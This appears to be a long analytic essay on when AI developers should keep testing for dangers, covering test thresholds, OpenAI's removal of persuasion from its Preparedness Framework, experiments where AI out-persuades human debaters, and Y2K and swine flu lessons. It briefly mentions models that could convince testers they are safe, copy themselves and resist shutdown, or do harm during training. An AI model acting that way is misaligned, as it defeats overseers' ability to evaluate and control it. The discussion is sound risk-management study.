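A threat that has become ten times less likely may therefore deserve as much testing as before if it would do ten times the harm. Greater harm doesn't always make testing more worthwhile, though. At a probability of 4% and a harm of 1,000, the safeguard is so clearly worth having that waiting for a test result would be a mistake, because the test might miss the threat.

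The more a test costs and the more damage it does, the narrower the range in which it is worth running. Pauker and Kassirer count a diagnostic procedure's risks to the patient against running it. AI evaluations can also do damage, as when OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 led to an attack on another company.

Such thresholds can make testers give up too early. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan points out that the usual calculation treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed. But many tests give a score, and the tester can choose how high it must be to count as an alarm. When a disease is rare, a higher cut-off may be better because it produces fewer false alarms.

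Suppose the developer raises the cut-off on the test that was worth nothing at *p* = 0.003. The test now catches only half of the real threats, but it sets off a false alarm in 0.5% of harmless models instead of 5%. About 23% of alarms are then true, which is enough to justify the safeguard, and the test is worth 0.12. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work because the developer already has the test. Before retiring an evaluation because of false alarms, its owners should at least check whether a different cut-off would make it worth keeping.

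### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can look up most of these inputs. Sensitivity is the easiest to measure, because testers can run the test on several positive controls and count how many it catches, but these trials are usually small. Suppose a test catches 8 of 10 controls. The best estimate of its sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. With an even prior, a pass leaves a concern of about 36% at the lower end and about 2% at the upper end. The true sensitivity may be lower than the trial suggests if the controls have planted capabilities, which may be easier to find.

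A developer can measure specificity in the same way, using models that lack the capability, such as those O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text. The chance that the threat returns is much harder to estimate. The developer might look at how often a threat reappeared in past releases, but there will be few of them. If the threat didn't reappear in any of five releases, the chance of return per release could still be as high as 45%, by the same calculation as for clean runs. Past releases may also be a poor guide to one with much more training. Meletis and colleagues write that it is almost impossible to use data to estimate the chance of introducing an infection, because there are too few similar cases. They suggest treating this chance as a belief, which may have a rational basis.

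The prior and the size of the harm are even harder to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A sceptic can reasonably object that a formula full of guesses only makes a developer's preferences look scientific. A company can choose a prior of 0.3% if it wants to drop a test, or 4% if it wants to keep its testing team busy.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to part of this objection by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against the launch. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and they have no alternative when they can't avoid a choice. A developer who stops testing without doing any arithmetic has still acted as if the threat were unlikely or the test weak. Writing down the numbers at least lets others dispute a particular one.

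The reply works better with ranges than with single numbers. With the harm still at 100, the safeguard at 5, the sensitivity at 0.8 and the specificity at 0.95, a test that costs 1 is worth running if the probability of the threat is between about 1.6% and 16%. One expert who says 2% and another who says 10% disagree by a factor of five, but both should run the test. If they say 0.5% and 2%, their disagreement affects the decision and is worth spending some time on.

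The same exercise shows which inputs hardly affect the decision. At a probability of 4%, this test is worth running as long as its sensitivity is above about a third, so a developer who is sure of the 4% doesn't need to know whether the sensitivity is 60% or 80%. If the probability could be either 4% or 0.4%, the developer should put its effort into finding out which, perhaps by checking whether the attackers it worries about still exist.

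Ranges don't protect against somebody who names an enormous harm. This is a version of what philosophers call Pascal's mugging, in which a big enough threatened loss seems to justify any precaution, however unlikely the loss. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses the problem for AI because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. That seems less convincing for a threat that has receded, since the claim then is that the probability has become small. The calculation does limit how much testing an enormous harm can justify, because a very large harm is a reason to add the safeguard without waiting for a test. But the safeguard may be expensive and protect against almost nothing, and I don't think arithmetic alone can settle how seriously to take such claims.

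The argument about flawed calculations raises a different difficulty for people who are confident that a threat has gone. Suppose a developer has a good argument that attackers have abandoned some method, and the threat is impossible if the argument is sound. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 25% chance of the threat in that case, the probability of the threat is 2.5%. With the costs used above, a test is worth about 1.7 at that probability, more than its cost of 1. So a developer may need to be a good deal more than 90% sure of such an argument to justify dropping the test.

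### Testing on a deadline

Evaluators rarely have time to run every test worth running. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, some outside testers said they now had much less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how much they can use it. Larger tests also need more computing power, which makes some security benchmarks too expensive to build.

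These limits reduce both the number of tests and how much each pass should lower concern. A team that planned 300 runs but has time for only 60 can show that the failure rate is below about 5%, rather than 1%. It will also have less time for elicitation. A pass after three weeks should therefore lower concern more than a pass after three days, even if the evaluation has the same name.

Keeping a test difficult enough is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, using serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about the flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Information about forty flaws, the number of challenges in Cybench, would cost $2 million to $4 million, and the flaws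 would go out of date as they do in any security test.

Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to settle what decision a set of tests will inform before building it, and to estimate how long the tests will stay relevant and how much upkeep they will need. They also warn evaluators with limited resources against relying on one excellent evaluation or on many poor ones, since either approach rarely supports a firm conclusion.

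Timing matters as much as money, because a test result can't inform a decision already made. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued after the July attack that release is no longer the important barrier, since a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, even a perfectly accurate test shortly before release comes too late for part of the danger, and some of the effort should move earlier. This applies mainly to models that act on their own, since release still matters a great deal for misuse by customers.

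Testers can save some effort by stopping once they have learned enough. Running 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each, and attempting every question five times, takes a million requests to a model (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). Pilditch, of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote a program that tracks the uncertainty in the estimated score during a test. It stops asking a question, or ends a whole task, when the uncertainty is small enough. In nine trials with about 2,000 planned attempts each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the attempts. The scores differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

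The savings may be smaller where successes are rare, because a few attempts can easily miss them. Pilditch therefore makes the program more cautious when the estimated score is below 1%, by multiplying the uncertainty by five. None of the nine trials had a score that low, and this safeguard was validated separately. The trials also used general tests of mathematics, science, knowledge and writing rather than tests of dangerous capabilities. Stopping early saves computing time and money and may help a team with limited access to a model, but it doesn't save the expert hours needed to design tasks or investigate alarms.

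When expert time is the scarcest resource, a test can be worth running and still be the wrong choice. Suppose a team has ten working days before a release. A full trial for a threat that has receded would take all ten days and be worth 2.8. Four shorter checks for other threats would take two and a half days each and be worth 0.9 each, or 3.6 in total, so the team should run the checks. If it had another ten days, it should run the trial too. How much testing counts as over-preparation therefore depends partly on how much time the developer gives its testers. A developer that gives them only three days can't fairly take the missing trial as a sign that the threat was too small to test for.

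## What followed when OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk?

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities covered by its *Preparedness Framework*. It would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for example to swing an election. Persuasion did not meet OpenAI's new rules for which dangers the framework should cover, though nothing suggested that its models had become less persuasive.

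### What OpenAI removed, and why

The framework's first version (OpenAI, December 2023) tracked cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It graded each risk from low to critical. A model was a low persuasion risk if its output was about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a medium risk if it was as convincing as typical human writing or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high-risk model would be as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", a vague term for someone who could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could get almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

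The reasoning behind this scale was that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of work, but a model could produce anything up to its own level with very little effort. OpenAI allowed itself to release a model only if the risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower, so a high rating for persuasion could have blocked a release.

The 2025 version tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

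- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach the framework's bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, on that scale, with those actors or at that cost, using the tools of about 2021.
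- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but didn't say which criteria they failed. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so they most likely failed on severity. A manipulated election can be a disaster for a country without killing thousands of people. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the last criterion was the only technical ground he could find. On either reading, OpenAI excluded persuasion because of the kind of harm it causes, and a model could become far more persuasive and still not meet the criterion.

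Some of the old category remained under other names. In 2023 OpenAI counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information) as part of persuasion. The 2025 version mentions deception under "undermining safeguards" and social engineering under "long-range autonomy", two areas on a new list for further research. The main part OpenAI dropped was persuasion of the public.

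### The case for usage rules

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to the framework, many of the problems also need solutions from society as a whole, such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from.

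There is a reasonable argument for dealing with malicious persuasion through terms of service. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought this approach was sensible, and who was unnamed because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He said that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release, and that it is a more amorphous and ambivalent danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, which takes the same skill as spreading them. Whether persuasion does harm depends on who uses it, on whom, and how often. Testers can't see any of that before release, but someone monitoring accounts afterwards may notice a thousand fake voters with the same script.

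The 2024 elections also gave some support to the view that people had overestimated the danger, although OpenAI's framework doesn't cite them. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, collected by *WIRED*. About half were not intended to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

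The 2024 findings are decent evidence that fake media did less damage than people had feared, but weak evidence about chatbots that argue with voters one at a time. The known cases were mostly images, recordings and videos. Chatbot conversations leave little for fact-checkers to find, and by 2026 there were reports of both political campaigns and covert influence operations using AI for them. The evidence on fake media is also incomplete, because a collection of known cases omits anything that nobody noticed or recognised as AI, and a count of items doesn't measure how many people changed their minds because of them.

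OpenAI's usage rules bind only its customers, so they don't restrain OpenAI itself, a model that manipulates people without being asked to, or someone who downloads another company's model.

### What the critics said

Mowshowitz accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thought this didn't excuse OpenAI from tracking persuasion at the upper levels of its own scale, because no law or labelling standard would help much against a model that can talk almost anyone into almost anything. He also disagreed that persuasion is reversible. People who have changed their minds may not want to change them back, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince its users, and perhaps its testers, that it wasn't dangerous. More generally, he argued that a company should track a danger long before it becomes a problem, and he feared that OpenAI would now start too late.

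Other critics spoke to Goldman and Kahn. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was fairly restrained. He read the change as moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for regulators or ordinary usage rules, and said it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, where AI's persuasive abilities were "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, objected that the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be far more dangerous to some people, such as children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks just as their systems seemed close to posing them.

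Bogen's worry can be checked against evidence, at least in part, because other people went on measuring persuasion after OpenAI had dropped it.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by a team from the UK AI Security Institute and three universities. The team registered its plans for each experiment in advance, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and published the results in June. It later added a follow-up survey. In total, the team analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

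In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. They used six models from four companies, including OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, and told the models to persuade by giving information.

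The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how much each group of people raised agreement, and the AI's lead over each group.

| Human persuaders | Points gained over control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
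| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research, and earned more the closer they came to the AI's results, with £1,000 for the best. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their score by 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it may not have helped. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly better than the AI.

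### Why the AI won

Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words and answered in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies about as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The researchers think the AI won by delivering more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the slowed one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The number of false claims a partner made had almost no bearing on whether people felt the partner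 had made things up.

The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, from about three per conversation to between four and five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was only as persuasive as they were. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, and the AI beat them by making so many. The researchers say their data can't show why more claims persuade. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

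The fourth experiment measured how much people donated. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The June version of the paper described the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the revised version describes it as more than three times as effective. The revised figures give a ratio of 3.2. This ratio compares increases over the control group, so it doesn't mean that the AI collected three times as much money. It is also imprecise, because the interval for the canvassers' increase runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence and a small change in that increase moves the ratio a lot. The difference between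 the two increases, 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1), is a better summary.

### From persuasion to severe harm

On OpenAI's old scale, these models were above the medium level, since they were easily more persuasive than a randomly chosen person. Whether they reached the high level is unknown, because its benchmark was a "country-wide change agent" and nobody has measured how persuasive one is. They were well short of the critical level, which required persuading almost anyone to act against their own interest. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a remarkable result for a quarter of an hour, but it was still under half of those participants, and only a view on a policy or part of a £1 bonus was at stake.

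The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The team had not registered this follow-up in advance.

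This gives OpenAI's position some support, because the harm from one conversation is hardly irremediable if most of the change in opinion wears off by itself. But an election result stands even if voters' opinions drift back after the vote. People may also talk to the same chatbot every day for years, and the experiments didn't test whether repetition makes the effect last. The fading also doesn't refute Mowshowitz's argument, which is about a much stronger persuader than any of these models.

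The bigger gap in the evidence is how many voters a campaign could reach. The researchers paid people to have these conversations, and a campaign would have to find voters willing to have them unpaid. Suppose 2% of voters do so just before the election, and one in ten of them switches sides as a result. Then 0.2% of voters have switched, and the margin between two candidates moves by 0.4 percentage points, which would change the result only in a very close election. To meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the candidate who won because of the campaign would then have to cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This could happen, but researchers can learn almost nothing about how likely it is by testing a chatbot.

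Hackenburg and colleagues are more worried about who gains influence. Rich campaigns and governments could replace professional persuaders with AI that is better and cheaper. If every side has the same AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. They also mention that cheap advocacy could instead help small charities and local activists against richer opponents. None of these outcomes resembles a mass-casualty event. That suggests OpenAI applied its severity criterion correctly, but it also casts doubt on using that criterion to decide whether anybody tests for persuasion before release.

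The experiments weaken the claim that persuasion is too hard to measure in time. Recruiting world champions takes months, but a developer that only wants to know whether its new model is more persuasive than the last one doesn't need them. About a thousand conversations per group were enough to estimate the AI's lead to within about 1.5 points. A thousand 20-minute conversations with each of two models would cost roughly £8,000 in participant pay at the researchers' rate of £12 an hour, plus staff time. But OpenAI's second criterion requires more than this comparison, because the test has to track the potential for severe harm, and the unnamed researcher's concern is still reasonable there.

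### Replication and nuclear weapons went to a research list

In the same revision, OpenAI moved two other dangers from its tracked categories to the framework's research list, which is for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. For these, OpenAI promises to develop the threat models and tests further, share summaries of its findings where feasible, and have its internal safety group review the results periodically. OpenAI made none of these promises about persuasion, though it said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are.

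OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, which had been part of the weapons category, a change that even Mowshowitz found acceptable. OpenAI said the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. It expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe, so they were severe enough to track but hard to measure. It continued to test whether its models refuse to help with such weapons.

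Mowshowitz strongly disliked OpenAI's other decision, to stop tracking autonomous replication. This is a model's ability to copy itself to new computers, pay for them, and resist attempts to shut it down. In 2023, OpenAI's critical rating applied to any model that could survive and replicate "in the wild" with little instruction. By 2025, OpenAI considered the threat model too immature to track. Mowshowitz replied that autonomy was advancing quickly and pointed to RepliBench, a new set of tests whose results he took to mean that models were close to replicating by themselves.

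Later results from the UK AI Security Institute fit his view of the trend. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best models' success rate on its replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The tests covered simplified versions of some of the steps involved, in controlled settings. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The real chance at each step may be lower, because companies check their customers and look for intruders, or higher, because a model can often try again.

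The framework says that OpenAI may make replication a tracked category again as the danger grows. It has no such entry for persuasion, and it names no result that would bring the old tests back. It says that OpenAI reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns something significant. An AI that beats world-champion debaters would seem to qualify as significant, but OpenAI has not announced a change for that reason.

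### Persuasion comes back through the law

In May 2026, OpenAI brought back a version of the category in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. One of the four systemic risks it lists is "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, giving as examples more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

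The return is mostly on paper so far. For hacking, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation it gives no tiers, and calls its approach exploratory because the area is so new. That explanation is odd, since OpenAI published four levels for the same danger in 2023. OpenAI repeats its view that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release. It says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but without tiers it is hard to see what result on persuasion would exceed them.

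The law has made OpenAI name persuasion as a danger again but does not require the company to resume testing for it, and persuasion is still absent from the *Preparedness Framework*.

That framework is due to change. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used it to classify its model Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes stricter requirements for training and release, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough. But by late November OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework, so how the new version will treat persuasion is unknown.

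There is little sign that persuasion is a priority. A model's hacking ability and the attack on Hugging Face prompted the rewrite. When OpenAI denied in August that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, it told ETV Bharat that it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). Those are the three tracked categories, and whoever used to run the persuasion tests may now be working on one of them.

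OpenAI moved part of the problem to its Model Spec, which has since changed. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the version of 29 October 2026 models should be honest and help users make their own decisions, which is roughly the opposite of manipulating them. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully follow the document. Finding out how far they fall short on persuasion would require testing them.

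## Was the preparation wasted if the threat never came?

OpenAI put staff time into persuasion tests and later stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. Judging whether such work was wasted requires distinguishing three claims: that the preparation prevented the harm, that the harm wouldn't have happened even without it, and that the preparation was useful for something else.

Let *h*₀ be the harm that would have happened without the preparation, *h*₁ the harm that did happen, *b* the value of any side benefits and *c* the cost. In hindsight, the preparation paid for itself if

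(*h*₀ − *h*₁) + *b* > *c*

When nothing goes wrong, the harm observed with preparation, *h*₁, is about zero. The dispute is over *h*₀, the harm that would have occurred without preparation, which nobody can observe directly. People who claim that preparation prevented harm need to find similar places that didn't prepare and suffered for it, or particular repairs that removed a serious fault. People who claim that the threat was absent need to find places that didn't prepare and did just as well, without being protected by somebody else's work. People who claim a side benefit need to identify a specific later use of the preparation and estimate how things would have gone without it.

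Whether the decision to prepare was sensible is a separate question, since someone who insures a house that never burns down hasn't made a mistake. The answer depends on the probabilities at the time and on whether more evidence could have changed the decision.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in January 2000 they might have read "00" as 1900. Governments and companies worked for years to find and correct such dates. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, puts American spending at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Fox Business' *Y2K* gives a later estimate by the research firm IDC of $134 billion in the United States and $308 billion worldwide, plus $13 billion that Americans spent on minor repairs in 2000 and 2001.

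Hundreds of faults appeared, including late Medicare payments and double charges on credit cards, but none caused serious disruption. The committee concluded that the effort had been justified. In *The Y2K scare* (2004), the economist John Quiggin discusses why governments overreacted. He thought most of the money had been wasted, because countries that did much less had no more trouble. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy for five weeks around the new year, but the country had no notable failures.

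Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, rejected this kind of comparison. In Barton's *New Zealand Herald* report, he said that countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. His point is fair for Vietnam but weaker for Italy. The Senate committee gave further explanations. Late starters could use diagnostic tools developed by others and lessons others had learned, and multinational companies repaired their own systems wherever they operated. Many organisations also put extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation, and some set their clocks back.

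If the committee is right, American spending contributed to Italy's success, so comparing the two countries understates the importance of prevention. Most of these late measures were cheap, however, and they worked. Doing nothing might have been a mistake, but a much smaller programme would probably have been enough for most systems.

Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in 1999. Accounting systems handle future dates, and for many organisations the 2000 financial year began early, so the consultancy Gartner expected 35% of failures to come in 1999 and 65% in 2000. Nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999. Gartner's figures implied about twice as many failures in 2000, so Quiggin doubled the 1999 count and got a best estimate of zero. That estimate is slightly too confident, because by the rule of three, a year with no failures is compatible with an expected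 number as high as three, which would mean about six in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired important systems by then. Still, six critical failures would have been far less serious than the collapse for which some people were storing food.

The start of 2000 was probably quiet partly because repairs prevented failures and partly because some of the predicted faults never existed. The most frightening predictions involved embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2 to 3% of them would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, after more testing, they projected 0.001%, so the threat from chips was mostly absent. The faults in business software were real. Over 70% of companies reported in surveys before January 2000 that they had already had some, though the public noticed almost none. Repairs must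 have prevented many more, but companies fixed the early faults so easily that they could often have saved money by repairing less important systems only after they failed.

Nobody knows how much of the $100 billion went to useful work. Quiggin found no serious evaluation after the event, and Slate's writers still knew of none in 2009. The Senate committee pointed out that organisations have no incentive to report a problem they can quietly fix.

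The committee also claimed lasting benefits. Some organisations discovered their lists of computer equipment were wrong or missing, and some documented their systems for the first time. Many replaced old equipment, but the US Department of Commerce thought some of this was "shifting forward" investment the organisations would have made eventually. The benefit of such a purchase is having the equipment a few years earlier, which is worth much less than the equipment itself.

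The best-known claim is that Y2K preparation helped with recovery from the attacks of 11 September 2001. A week after the attacks, *Y2K plans aided in recovery, but more planning needed* (Mearian, 2001) reported that IT managers thought Wall Street's $5 billion of Y2K spending was paying off. The chief information officer of Nasdaq's parent company was glad to have rehearsed a disaster. *An unexpected benefit from the Y2K IT scare* (Pack) quotes an account in which the Federal Reserve's Y2K committee "proved to be a windfall of emergency planning".

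These claims are plausible, but the managers were judging their own industry's spending, and experts told Mearian that past disaster plans had often ignored communications and staffing problems. A company can also rehearse a disaster without rewriting its software. The recovery is therefore some evidence that the emergency planning was valuable, but that planning accounted for only part of the $5 billion.

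### The 1976 swine flu programme

In March 1976 American health officials feared that a new strain of swine flu would cause a pandemic like the one in 1918. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, proposed vaccinating almost the whole population and gave his superiors two weeks to decide. President Ford agreed. *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study Neustadt and Fineberg wrote for the next administration's health secretary, reports that more than 40 million people received the vaccine and the disease never reappeared.

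The threat was absent, so prevention can't explain this outcome. The strain had not come back in the months before vaccination began that autumn, and it didn't spread among the roughly 175 million Americans who never had the vaccine.

The programme also did harm. The government suspended vaccination in December after doctors linked the vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which the introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book describes as often paralysing and sometimes fatal. Even at a rate of one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, the vaccine would have caused 400 cases. Public health authorities lost credibility as well.

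One of the scientists involved later described the advisers' reasoning as a table with four boxes, covering a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. The advisers counted only a pandemic without a programme as avoidable harm. They counted a programme without a pandemic, which is what happened, as good public health. An AI developer makes the same mistake if it assumes an unnecessary safeguard has no downside.

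In *Reflections*, their chapter of lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for combining the decisions to make the vaccine and to give it, which had different deadlines, but they don't conclude that the officials should have done nothing. Manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs, which they had to order at once, but vaccination could have waited. The government could have prepared the vaccine and started giving it only after a second outbreak of an agreed size. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if they already had the vaccine, they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of the disease reappearing. Two months might have been too slow against a fast-moving virus, but nobody had properly compared that danger with the danger of vaccinating people unnecessarily.

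At the advisers' meeting on 10 March, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what information would make the group change its mind. The group did not answer. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that before officials commit to a plan, they state what evidence would make them change it, by when, and what they would change it to.

They also want officials to write down every assumption behind the plan, such as that one dose per person will be enough, that the public will accept the vaccine, and that the states can deliver it in three months. Officials should record how far the disease is likely to spread separately from how severe it is likely to be. Two experts may both support vaccination even though one expects a mild pandemic and the other thinks a severe one is possible but very unlikely. If they record only their agreement, nobody will know which new facts should change the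 plan. Ford had this problem when he reviewed the programme that summer. His advisers told him that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown, so he had no particular reason to stop.

Neustadt and Fineberg wished the experts had put numbers on their beliefs, since two people who give different numbers have to explain why. The doctors thought it unprofessional to give numbers without laboratory evidence. Asking Alexander's question can draw out some of the same detail from people who won't state a probability.

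### A smallpox vaccine used against mpox

The smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS is a much stronger example of a side benefit. Older smallpox vaccines can cause severe side effects in people with weakened immune systems or eczema. *Mpox Vaccines*, from NIAID, the US government's main funder of infectious disease research, describes how the institute supported JYNNEOS as a safer alternative from the first laboratory studies through mid-stage trials. According to the FDA, the US drug regulator, the purpose was to protect these people in a bioterrorist attack with smallpox. No such attack has happened, and nobody can say whether the stockpile deterred one.

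In 2022 mpox, a disease caused by a virus related to smallpox, spread through many countries. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the United States recorded more than 30,000 cases, and the true number was probably much higher. The US government already had a suitable licensed vaccine, a manufacturer and a supply in bulk storage, and it shipped more than a million vials during the outbreak.

The FDA had approved JYNNEOS for both smallpox and mpox in 2019, three years before the outbreak, so supporters of the programme didn't invent this use afterwards. Without the programme, the safer vaccine wouldn't have existed for at least the first months of the outbreak, because developing it had taken well over a decade. It would be harder to work out whether the benefit justified the investment of roughly $2 billion, because that would require estimating how many infections the vaccine prevented and how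 serious they would have been.

The stockpile did much worse than the knowledge behind it. Pharmaceutical Technology, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the United States had about 20 million doses at the time of the outbreak but most had expired. Supplies ran short in July and August 2022, and the FDA authorised a dose one-fifth the usual size, injected into the skin. The government had ordered a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life in 2017.

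### Biology tests and the safeguards of 2025

AI developers tested whether their models could help people make biological weapons before the models could give much help. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction, and the company judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below it not to need stronger safeguards. The tests were still useful because they showed that the model had improved on some of the biology tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore began preparing stronger safeguards for its next top model without knowing whether that model would need them.

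Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tasks. Some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tested. Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold, so it activated the new safeguards. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, had improved only modestly and kept the ordinary safeguards. In this case, the earlier tests gave Anthropic a baseline, so they were useful even though the earlier models had passed them.

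The new safeguards included classifiers that block a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to stop thieves taking the model's weights. Anthropic had already tested the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by offering outsiders a reward for getting past them.

Anthropic thus did roughly what Neustadt and Fineberg wished Sencer had done. It prepared the protection early and decided separately when to use it. It also said it might remove the protection if it found that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It was less precise about what evidence would establish that, and its tests were poor at producing definite results close to the threshold.

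In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can search the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of High capability, but applied the safeguards for that level anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who believed releasing the agent without those safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

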